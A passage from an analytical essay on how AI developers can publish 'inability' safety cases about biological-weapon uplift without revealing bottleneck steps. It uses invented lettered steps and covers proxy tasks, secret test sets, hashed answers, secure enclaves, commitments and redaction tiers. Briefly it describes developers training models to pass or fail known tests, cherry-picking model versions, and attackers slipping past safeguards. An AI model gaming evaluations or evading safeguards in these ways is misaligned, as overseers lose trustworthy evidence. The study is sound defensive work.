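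Finally, the developer would need well over a thousand participants to show that the model leaves C below 0.06, as a cap of 1.2 requires, even if it already knew the exact rate with ordinary tools.

### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

Both the total and the cap depend on multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Anterola and colleagues use the same method for cyberattacks and point out that it follows from a general rule of probability, provided that each figure is the chance of completing a step given success at all the earlier ones. A developer can still apply the rule to the wrong list of steps or the wrong probabilities.

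The list must be complete. Suppose the developer overlooked a sixth step, F, which succeeds one time in ten with ordinary tools and half the time with the broad model. The true uplift would then be about 8 rather than 1.6. If the model gave no help at F, the uplift would still be 1.6, but the developer cannot have tested whether the model helps at a step it did not know about.

There must also be no route around the bottleneck. If an attacker can get past C in either of two ways, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

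1 − (1 − chance of the first) × (1 − chance of the second).

Anterola and colleagues apply this formula to a stage of a cyberattack that has alternative routes. If a bypass in the invented example works 2% of the time with ordinary tools and 30% with the broad model, the attacker's chance of getting past C rises from 6.9% to 33.5%, and the total uplift is 7.8. A developer that tested only C itself would still report an uplift of 1.6.

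The third assumption is that the figures are truly conditional. A model might give no advice about C but help the attacker do better work at B, which then makes C easier. If this raised the chance of success at C from 0.05 to 0.10, the total uplift would double to 3.2. A test of C in which every participant starts from the same prepared materials would not detect this effect. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore links between stages and do not vary the chances of success with the attacker's skill. Ignoring skill would be a serious error in a bottleneck argument, because C stops untrained attackers but not specialists.

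A developer can publish all three assumptions without helping an attacker. It can also publish how many specialists looked for missing steps and bypass routes, how long they spent and whether they worked independently of each other.

### Lettered steps

The developer can label the steps with letters instead of names and publish the standard of evidence that each step had to meet. The standard might require, for example, that at least two outside specialists confirm that each step is necessary, that at least 120 people attempt a harmless version of it, and that the testers spend at least 200 hours on elicitation. Readers can then see how many steps there are and how the argument fits together without learning what the steps are. They can also judge whether the standard is strict enough and compare it with other developers' standards.

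The testing standard has to be the same for every step, since using extra participants for step C would single it out. This phrasing therefore requires more testing, because the developer must test the easy steps as thoroughly as the hard ones. The developer should also assign the letters at random, so that readers can't infer anything from their order.

Omitting a step can reveal as much as describing it differently from the others. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025), which urges software makers to publish their analyses of possible attacks, warns that leaving out a real, unaddressed threat gives attackers "a good hint". A developer that described its evidence for A, B, D and E but not C would give attackers the same kind of hint about C.

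Even with a strict, uniform standard, readers learn only how the developer gathered its evidence. A developer could meet the standard at every step on its list even if the list is wrong.

### Broad phases and the case of xAI

The developer could also group the steps into phases, for instance an early phase with A and B and a late phase with C, D and E, and state that its argument depends on the late phase. Readers then know roughly which skills the attack must require for the argument to hold, so they can ask whether the actor profile is realistic. This helps an attacker less than naming C would. In the earlier calculation, knowing to work on C raised the attacker's chance of success from 3.9% to 13.2%. Knowing only to choose among C, D and E raises it to 5.6%, which is less than a fifth of the increase from knowing C. If the late phase contained only C and D, the chance would rise to 7.4%,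 and if it contained only C, naming the phase would reveal as much as naming the step.

Testing a whole phase, with participants working through C, D and E in sequence, captures any effect of one step on the next. But only 1.75% of untrained people, or about 2 in a group of 120, would complete the late phase with ordinary tools, so a trial of ordinary size would detect only a very large uplift.

xAI has published something close to a list of phases. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) named five "critical steps" toward biological and chemical weapons, some with more detailed entries beneath them. The company wrote that people commonly call such steps bottlenecks, and that it had identified them with experts from four outside organisations, including the research institute RAND and the United States standards agency NIST. It used the list to describe its safeguards, not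 to argue inability. Filters block conversations about the listed topics, and xAI accepted a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal test. The list told users what the filters covered, but it also told everyone which steps the company and its advisers considered critical.

Later that year, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the August framework and those of 11 other developers. They called xAI's list the leading practice in the industry because no other developer had published this kind of risk model in its framework. They found it "commendable" that xAI had done so, but wrote that the list read more like a set of points for intervention than an account of how harm would come about, and that it covered only one pathway.

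xAI received 50% for publishing its risk models, 2% for its modelling method and 50% for having others validate the models. With the weights that Stelling and colleagues assign to these criteria, the overall mark for risk modelling was 31%, second only to Meta's 41%. The publication criterion allows developers to redact dangerous information. But the reasons given for the 50% do not discuss whether the list was itself dangerous, and Stelling and colleagues recommended that xAI publish full risk models for its other areas of risk too.

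The 2% is more useful to a developer that wants to keep its steps secret. xAI had not explained how it derived its list or why it believed it had considered all the relevant pathways. A decomposition needs both of these side-claims, and xAI could have explained much of its method without publishing the list.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still included the list in December 2025. In the June 2026 version, xAI still wrote that it identifies critical steps, "commonly referred to as bottlenecks", but no longer named them in the part on weapons. xAI does not explain the change there, so safety may or may not have been the reason. The new wording would probably score lower for publication on Stelling and colleagues' criteria.

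### Reporting proxy tasks

A proxy task is a harmless task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats failure on such tasks as evidence that a model lacks the capability to cause the corresponding harm. The developer can describe the proxy task and report the model's actual results, instead of a summary, without revealing the dangerous step, provided that nobody can work it out from the proxy.

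Meeting that condition weakens the evidence. The more closely a task resembles C, the more reviewers can learn from a failure on it, but the more attackers can learn about C from its description. The developer can reveal less by publishing results for proxies of all five steps together or by keeping the tasks secret, but either choice makes it harder for outsiders to judge the proxies.

Goemans and colleagues consider a proxy task adequate if a model's failure to reach the threshold implies that the risk in question is of no concern. A model that could help with C should therefore almost never fail the proxy. Suppose that a developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can help with C, and that a model that cannot help fails the proxy 90% of the time. The table shows how much the developer learns from a failure. All the figures are invented.

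| How often a model that *can* help with C would fail the proxy | Chance that the model can help with C, after it fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 30% |

In the last row the developer learns nothing, because the task is so hard, or so unlike C, that every kind of model fails it equally often. A difficult proxy is a weak test for an inability argument, even though it can look like a strict one. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does badly, particularly under commercial pressure to release it. They suggest that outsiders validate the choice.

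To justify the threshold, the developer has to know which score would make a difference in practice, and that depends on how people at different skill levels perform without the model. Goemans and colleagues would ideally measure this by experiment, but they caution that volunteers may not share an attacker's motives or constraints.

A model can also fail because the testers did not try hard enough. The amount of elicitation needed depends on the actor profile, since a skilled attacker will give the model better prompts and tools than a novice. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers continue until no known technique would predictably produce a large improvement. Some attackers may still have better data for retraining the model than the testers do, so the threshold should include a margin.

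### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five harmless tasks that stood in for a procedure with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

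Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence, which 4 of the 77 people with language models completed (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied success at a typical task of this sort by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74, a moderate handicap, to 2.62.

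The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the core sequence. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger share of the language-model group also succeeded at 21 of the 22 intermediate points tracked. An inability claim that counted only completed sequences would leave out this partial help.

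The estimate for a typical task is also difficult to use in a bottleneck argument. If a developer took 2.62 as the cap for each of five steps, the cap on the total would be more than 120, which is too high to be reassuring. Multiplying the central estimate is unreliable too. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give a total of about 2.9, but the same analysis estimated the uplift for the whole core sequence at 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others, so the average for a single task differs from the chance of success given success at the earlier tasks, which is what the multiplication requires.

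The choice of proxy made a large difference. Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, had clearly improved written plans in Anthropic's own trials. Hong and colleagues also note that language models outperform experts on some written biology tests. They suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. If so, written tests overstate the help that novices get in a laboratory. This error makes an inability argument about novices more cautious, but the same can't be assumed for specialists, who are better at spotting and correcting a model's mistakes.

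The trial supports only the limited claim that models from mid-2025 probably did not multiply novices' success at a typical task of this kind by more than about 2.6. It cannot show that a model released in late 2026 is equally unhelpful. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", since both the models and people's skill in using them are changing. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. To test a newer model, a developer could reuse the design with more participants or easier intermediate goals.

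An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results and approved publication. If a developer's proxy tasks followed its own threat model more closely, a board might not approve.

### One claim in two versions

The table sets out one claim about the broad model under the headings of the Goemans template. In a real case, the full version would name the steps instead of using letters. The developer could claim the limit of 3.2 calculated earlier, but that figure depends on the model's results at all five steps. The claim in the table depends only on the model's result at C, and would hold even if the model made success at every other step certain. For simplicity, it treats the success rates with ordinary tools as exact, but a real case would need a margin for those too.

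The public version gives a total, uses a uniform standard of evidence, and describes the proxy tasks in general terms. A developer would write it separately, because deleting words from the full version could leave gaps that point to C.

| Part | Full version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | For an untrained attacker, the model multiplies the chance of completing the attack by at most 7.9, from 1.26% to 10%. | For an attacker without specialist training, the model multiplies the chance of completing the attack by at most 8, compared with ordinary tools. |
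| Argument | The attacker must complete A, B, C, D and E. The chance of completing the whole attack cannot exceed the chance of completing C, which is at most 0.10 with the model. | The attacker must complete all five steps. The chance of completing the whole attack cannot exceed the chance of completing any one of them, and the limit follows from the test results. |
| Evidence | In the proxy task for C, 6 of 120 untrained people succeeded with the model. With ordinary tools, the chances at the five steps are 0.9, 0.8, 0.05, 0.7 and 0.5. | For each step, at least 120 untrained people attempted a harmless task with the model. The limit allows for chance variation in their results. |
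| Side-claims | The proxy for C needs the same skills as C. No step is missing, and no known route avoids C. | Outside specialists compared every proxy task with the step it represents, and searched for missing steps and alternative routes. |
| Defeaters | A bypass around C would break the limit. Specialists complete C with a chance of 0.6, so the claim does not cover them. | An alternative route that the specialists missed would break the limit. The claim does not cover trained attackers or an increase in the number of attempts. |

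## Testing a model on tasks that stay secret

In the public version of the claim about the broad model, the developer states that people attempted a harmless task for each step but does not publish the tasks. Developers also test models directly with written questions, which are just as hard to publish because they and their answers can help an attacker. A developer can still report results from secret questions in several ways, which differ in who can read the questions and whom the public has to trust.

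### Dangers of the test set itself

A good test set collects in one file what specialists know about the hardest parts of an attack. EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, wrote *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) in response to questions from the US AI Safety Institute. It warns that people could misuse such tests to find and pursue hazards, and that detailed results could show them how to get round a model's safeguards. EBRC recommends controlling access to the methods, the test sets and the results. A developer can limit the damage from a theft by giving each specialist the questions for only one step and commissioning the same number for every step, so that a thief with one file would not know which step matters most.

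Test questions also leak into models' training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models that other researchers examined. Leaked questions usually raise a model's score, making it look more capable than it is. In an inability argument, that error is on the cautious side. But if the answers leak too, the model may learn the dangerous material that the testers were looking for.

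A developer that knows the questions could also train its model to fail them, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives as a reason to hide test content from developers. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared training data so that a model passed a known test with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new examples of the same kind. The same precautions apply to an inability argument, even though the model there has to do badly rather than well. The developer should finish the model before seeing any questions, and testers should not reuse questions the developer has seen. The drawback for dangerous topics is that specialists have to write down more hazardous material for each new test.

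### Test sets held by the developer or by someone else

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the test set. It pays specialists to write questions and answers, runs the model on the questions, and publishes whether the model stayed below the limit at every step. Its staff can see where the model goes wrong and try prompts or tools that might elicit better performance. But the public has to trust the developer to choose suitable questions, grade the answers fairly and report the outcome honestly.

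An outside specialist can instead hold the questions and send them to the model over the internet, but the questions then reach the developer's servers as readable text. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind announcement by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), says that contracts and no-logging agreements have long protected outsiders' questions. Trask and colleagues object that questions could still end up in training data by accident.

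A third party can also run a standing test and return only scores. The consortium MLCommons does this with AILuminate, which grades how safely AI systems respond to prompts about hazards. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. The public sees an overall grade and one for each kind of hazard. MLCommons cautions that a good result does not mean a model is safe, that the prompts are artificial, and that results vary considerably. A test of safe behaviour also cannot support an inability argument, because a model that knows an answer but refuses to give it would score well. To support that argument, the third party would need a version of the model without refusals, and questions about each step of the attack.

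The third party would also have to decide what to report, because a single total can hide a high score on the step that matters. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) considers a test in which 10% of the questions are high-stakes, so a model could score 10% by answering only those correctly. Similarly, if 20 of 200 questions concerned C, a model that had mastered only C could look almost useless. To avoid this without identifying C, the third party can privately check each step's score against its limit and report only whether the model stayed below all five limits.

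The result also depends on how many versions of a model the developer submits. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. A developer that wanted to show that its model lacked a capability would publish the worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model passes if it correctly answers no more than 2 of 20 questions about C. A model that can answer 15% of such questions would pass about 40% of the time. If the developer submitted five equally capable versions, at least one would pass 93% of the time. The third party should therefore report how many versions it tested and base its verdict on the highest score.

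### Publishing hashed answers

Bricman proposes a way to test models in the open without publishing the answers. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a code of fixed length. Anyone can calculate the code from the text, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Websites use the same technique to check passwords without storing them. Bricman's procedure has four stages:

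1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers, and sends the hashed version to an auditor.
2. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer those they can and hash their answers too.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or on which their codes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, with the hashed answers.

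A developer then hashes its model's answers and counts the matches. Even the auditor never receives the experts' answers in readable form.

Two answers that differ by one letter produce unrelated codes, so the method works only for questions with a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. It cannot grade a plan or advice on why an attempt failed, which may be the help someone stuck at C needs.

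Short answers are also easier to guess. An attacker can solve a yes-or-no question by hashing both words, and may solve a question about a chemical by hashing a list of common ones. Bricman suggests using a hash function so slow that one core of an ordinary processor manages about one guess a minute. A list of 10,000 candidates would then take a week on one core, but less than two hours on 100. An AI model could shorten the search by putting the most likely answers first. The published codes could also make an unreliable model more dangerous. A model that gives the right answer once in a hundred tries is of little use to someone who can't tell which try was right, but the codes would let them check.

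The greatest problem for a bottleneck argument is that the questions stay readable and so reveal the steps. Bricman acknowledges this attention hazard and adds that visibly hiding the answers may make people keener to find them. He suggests adding less sensitive questions as false leads, but a model could then get a low total score despite mastering the high-stakes questions. He also notes that a developer could misreport its score. The method suits topics where only the answers are dangerous, which is unlikely to be true of a bottleneck step.

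### Testing in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip has a secret key, built in at the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. Before sending any data, an outsider can check that the signed hash matches the software they expect. A developer can then put its model into the enclave, and an evaluator can put in the questions, without either showing them to the other.

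Trask and colleagues describe how two parties can do this with PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined. The party that starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other privilege. Both check the signed hash. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the questions, so each can write code that fits the other's material. They then upload the real versions and the code, and each side reads and approves the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own code, but those parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to the parties they agreed on, and shuts down.

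OpenMined tried an early form of this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes. Data transfer and computing took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test. Beers and Toner (2025) add in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the design hid the questions from Anthropic but let it read the evaluation code. In a bottleneck test, code that sorted the questions by step could reveal the structure of the threat model, so the evaluator would have to use neutral labels and groups of equal size.

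A later prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), also linked the result to a particular model. The enclave signs a record that connects hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to one overall result. The record goes into a public log, so users can later check that they are talking to the model the auditor tested. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to make it fit, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. In an inability test, this difference would favour the developer, because the tested model would look less capable than the one people use.

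The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026, when Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit, tested it on private AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects including chemical and biological hazards. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This time the enclave included a graphics chip, and in *Double Blind Evals* Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%. They published no scores, so the pilot is evidence that organisations can agree on such a test, but not of what the model can do. The model was also about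 a year old, as Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* dates from July 2025.

The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead although nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. An enclave's guarantee also depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that checked the signed record. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this last role requires more trust in Google, and they plan to improve this.

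Beers and Toner wrote in 2025 that the fundamental research problems were solved and that larger models would mainly require engineering. But engineering mistakes can break the guarantee. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm found 28 problems in an enclave-based service for processing private messages, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections.

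Enclaves also make elicitation harder. The developer, who knows best how to get good results from its model, cannot see the questions, and the evaluator who wrote them does not know the model. A low score may therefore only show that nobody adapted the prompts to the task. The two could practise on mock questions first, but any that resembled the real ones enough to help would also give the developer a good idea of the secret. Enclaves are most useful when the evaluator knows something the developer must not learn, as when a government's questions draw on classified knowledge.

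### Fixing the list of steps before the test

Even if the questions stay secret, a developer can change its argument after seeing the results. Suppose the developer of the "narrow" model expects it to fail at C, but finds it raises the chance of success there from 0.05 to 0.50. The developer could drop C from the list, or claim that the argument had always rested on E, where the model gives no help.

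A cryptographic commitment would expose such a change. The developer publishes a hash of the list before testing and shows the list to a reviewer afterwards. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a commitment must reveal nothing about its content and must prevent anyone from later passing off different content as the original.

For the invented attack, the developer would write a file containing the names of the five steps, the actor profile, the limit for each step and a long random number. Hashing this file might give a code that begins 4e91. If the developer replaced step C with another step, the code might begin b07c instead. (Both codes are invented, and real ones are much longer.) The developer would publish the first code, run the tests and then give the reviewer the file. The reviewer would hash the file and check that the whole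 code matches the published one.

The random number prevents attackers from guessing the list. Suppose the file contained only the list, and an attacker knew 20 steps that might be on it. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 ways to choose five of them in order. An ordinary computer could hash all of these in seconds and find the one that matches the published code. If the file also contained a 60-digit random number, the attacker would have to try every list with every possible number, which no computer could do.

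Some proposals would use commitments in AI testing. *PRML*, a funding proposal, would have testers hash the pass mark, the measure and the dataset before a test, and get a timestamp from an independent authority. It notes that no system for this is widely adopted. *Safety cases we can check together*, a forum post, suggests that developers publish a hash of each model they deploy and deposit a copy for release on a schedule fixed in advance, for instance once public models are stronger on every tracked risk. That timing suits a model better than a list of steps, because a step can stay hard for attackers long after the tested model is obsolete. We found no developer that had committed to its step list before testing.

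A dishonest developer could publish codes for several lists and later show the reviewer only the convenient one. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out rules for auditing AI research agents, handles a similar problem by counting every official audit started, even if unfinished, against an error allowance fixed in advance. A reviewer could likewise ask for every code the developer has published for a model. The reviewer would find it harder to rule out that the developer tested the model privately before choosing the list, unless someone else holds the questions.

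A commitment lets the reviewer confirm that the list did not change, but not that it was correct. If the developer overlooked a way around C, the reviewer can confirm only that the list had the same gap before the test.

### Questions that miss the real difficulty

Even with the right list, the test can be too small. Each question is hazardous to write and store, so testers may use only a few. The table shows what they can conclude if a model gets every question about C wrong. A model with the success rate in the second column would still get them all wrong about one time in twenty.

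| Questions about C, all answered wrongly | Highest success rate that the test does not rule out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

The five rows in the 2024 pilot were enough to try out an enclave, but too few to show that a model lacks an ability. To rule out a success rate of 10%, testers need at least 29 questions, and more if some are rewordings of others.

Extra questions do not help if they measure the wrong thing. EBRC warns that results from current evaluations do not yet correlate well with success in the laboratory. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that inferring a model is safe because it fails proxy tasks rests on an implicit assumption, which outsiders cannot examine if the tasks are secret.

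The developer can offer some indirect evidence that its secret questions measure what makes each step hard. For each step, it could give the questions both to people who can complete the harmless version and to people who have tried and failed. If both groups score about the same, the questions do not measure that difficulty. The developer can publish whether the successful group did clearly better on all five steps without revealing a question or a score.

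## Redacting the safety case for each audience

By the end of testing, the developer has a full version of the safety case, including the names of the steps, the secret questions and the scores. Few people should read all of it. A government biologist may need the list of steps to look for gaps in it, while a journalist needs to know whom the claim covers and how far to trust it. The developer therefore has to write several versions for different readers.

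### Three reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* presents early thinking from the industry body's member firms on what to share with each audience. It sorts what a biological safety test produces into three tiers. The Forum would share an item more widely only if it had high confidence that doing so would create no information hazard or attention hazard.

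Public reports would cover the research question, the general methods, the participants' backgrounds, the main findings and the limitations. Fully specified threat models and detailed methods and interpretation of the results would go to trusted networks, which include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. Training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model would go only to those who need them to guard against the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency.

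The table applies the tiers to the invented five-step attack and the "broad" model, which helps at steps A, B and D but not at C.

| Part of the case | Public | Trusted experts | A few responsible parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Actor profile and number of steps | Names of the steps and why each is hard | The same, with sensitive sources |
| Test tasks | One harmless example | A description of the tasks for every step | Questions and answer keys |
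| Results | The model multiplies an untrained attacker's chance of success by at most 8 | Results at each step, with the human baseline | Full transcripts |
| Elicitation | Hours spent and general methods | The techniques used | Exact prompts |
| A weakness in the safeguards | Nothing until the developer has fixed it | That a weakness exists, without the model or method | How to exploit it |

The middle column allows too much detail for some threats. The Forum adds that fully specified threat models should stay mostly private, even within trusted networks, if the potential harm is very large. Inability arguments often concern such threats. The developer might give most trusted experts just the broad phases of the attack, and show the names of the steps only to the few who check whether the list is complete.

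Two other parts of the Forum's advice suit a general test of biological knowledge better than a bottleneck argument. The Forum recommends publishing the human baseline, because readers need it to interpret the model's score and it probably would not increase the risk. But a baseline for each step would reveal the bottleneck. The Forum also recommends publishing one example question with any hazardous detail blacked out. A specialist may deduce the missing detail from the rest of the question, so it is safer to write a harmless example instead.

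Secrets about a bottleneck also need to be kept longer than most secrets about a model. The Forum suggests that a developer could share a vulnerability more widely once it has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. A developer can repair its model's safeguards, but has no comparable way to make the list of steps harmless. Before sharing that list more widely, it would need a reason to think attackers no longer benefit from knowing that step C is hard.

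### Openness about a failed test

According to the Forum, some experts think developers should publish more detail of every kind when they make an inability claim. These experts reason that the details have less potential for harm because tests found the dangerous capability to be absent, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim. If a model does cross a threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk.

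A failed test reduces the data hazard but leaves the attention hazard in place. The experts are right about the model's answers, which contain few correct instructions if the model failed at C, although a specialist might still learn something by correcting the mistakes. The attention hazard remains because "C is hard" is a fact about the attack, and it is true whichever model the developer tests.

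The attention hazard can grow when a later model is able to help with the bottleneck step. Suppose a developer publishes a full inability argument about the broad model, and a year later someone releases the "narrow" model, which raises the chance of success at C from 0.05 to 0.50. An attacker gets past the new model's safeguards just long enough to get help with one step. If the attacker picks that step at random, the average chance of completing the attack is 3.5%. An attacker who has read the old safety case will ask about C, and then the chance is 12.6%. Knowing which step to ask about gave an attacker no advantage with the old model, because it could not help at C. The gain with the new model is smaller if most attackers would have asked about C anyway.

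The argument that outsiders should be able to check the safety case is stronger, but it mainly supports openness about method. The developer can publish how it ran the tests and searched for missing steps without identifying C. Reviewers need the threat model to check whether C is the hardest step, and the developer can show it to more of them without publishing it.

Omissions can also reveal results if the amount the developer publishes depends on the results, as it may for 8 of the Forum's 18 categories of information. Suppose the developer publishes a verdict on all five lettered steps for one model, but only on A, B, D and E for its successor. Readers will suspect that the new model passed at C. To avoid this, the developer can choose, before testing, a level of detail it could still accept if the model did well. Readers would then learn less about a model that did badly, but they could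 infer nothing from what the developer left out.

### Anthropic's rules for redaction

Few developers have published detailed rules for redacting their own reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months and keeping redactions to a minimum. Its open-ended list of reasons for redacting includes obeying the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify each one briefly, but expects many of the justifications to be very general.

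Anthropic's earlier reports gave narrower grounds for redaction. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had cut text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify the disclosure. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 repeated this almost word for word. This wording required the company to weigh commercial secrecy against the public's interest. The newer list of reasons does not require this, although Anthropic asks outside reviewers to judge whether its redactions strike a reasonable balance.

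The policy also gives employees different versions of the report. At least 200 receive the complete report, and all staff with regular clearance receive one with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, the policy was to give the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share that widely, especially as the company grows. A list of bottleneck steps would be both important and sensitive in this way.

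Even 200 readers are a lot for such a list. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year would be 18% with 200 readers and 2% with 20. But employees who can compare the two versions can also object if the public one misleads, and a smaller group is less likely to include someone willing to do so. The developer could let the larger group read the rest of the report and put the names of the steps in an annex for a smaller group.

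The policy also defines a "significantly redacted" report as one that omits so much that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. A bottleneck argument without its steps could easily meet that definition, but the decision on whether it does rests with Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Heavy redaction makes an outside review compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Otherwise, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted argument about biological weapons without outside review.

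### What Anthropic has withheld

In May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its stronger protections against misuse for weapons, it published a redacted account of them, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*. The report opens with a general notice that the internal version contains more detail. The notice lists three kinds of sensitive content: proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining. The preliminary analyses are neither a hazard nor a trade secret. The main text does not mark where Anthropic removed anything.

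Anthropic's policy at the time required it to make "a compelling case" that it had sufficiently mapped out the threats. In the part of the report on this requirement, it wrote only that the details of its threat models were internal. It did publish a summary showing that it had consulted Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and that it expected an attacker without expertise to need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months. But readers could not judge whether the threats it had considered were the right ones, or whether any were missing.

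Anthropic was more open about its cuts in its February 2026 risk report. The section on known chemical and biological weapons marks ten places where text is missing. The missing text includes a whole subsection on safeguards, one way around the safeguards, and details of how Anthropic vets customers it exempts from its filters. Most of the markers give public safety as the reason, but two consist only of the word "redacted".

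All ten cuts are in the passages about safeguards and ways to defeat them. The threat model has no marked cuts, yet it does not list the steps of an attack. Anthropic may never have put the steps in the full report, or it may have written the public description at a more general level. A promise to disclose every redaction does not cover details that the company left out when it wrote the report.

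The test results in the February report show how to publish a finding without its most dangerous part. Biosecurity staff from Deloitte judged that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in "certain parts" of the path to a biological weapon, and Anthropic did not name the parts. In a test for the section on novel weapons, experts with doctorates worked on a detailed laboratory protocol. Anthropic had decided that it could rule out the capability if the protocols averaged at least 1.8 critical failures, and they averaged 5.6. Readers can see that the result was well above the threshold, but not which steps went wrong, and they still have to trust the graders' decision about what counted as critical.

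Some of the detail on novel weapons was missing because it had not been worked out. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed detailed threat models showing which kinds of AI help would matter most. That admission is valuable because readers might otherwise have assumed the company was withholding a finished analysis. A developer that does not publish a threat model should at least say whether it has one.

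Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, five weeks after its promise to disclose every redaction took effect. The report is 186 pages long, according to thezvi, who wrote that it had moderately improved his view of the company, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Under the new rule, a silent omission would break the company's own policy, but outsiders still have no direct way to detect one. Thezvi also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not.

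The August section on chemical and biological weapons discloses a lapse that reflects badly on Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on those contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. While the gap was open, describing it could have helped someone exploit it. Anthropic reported it about four months after it closed, as the Forum's advice on repaired vulnerabilities would allow. The disclosure is evidence that the company does not cite public safety to hide every embarrassing fact. It is weaker evidence about how the company handles the threat models, which it has more reason to keep secret permanently.

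### Redaction clauses in law

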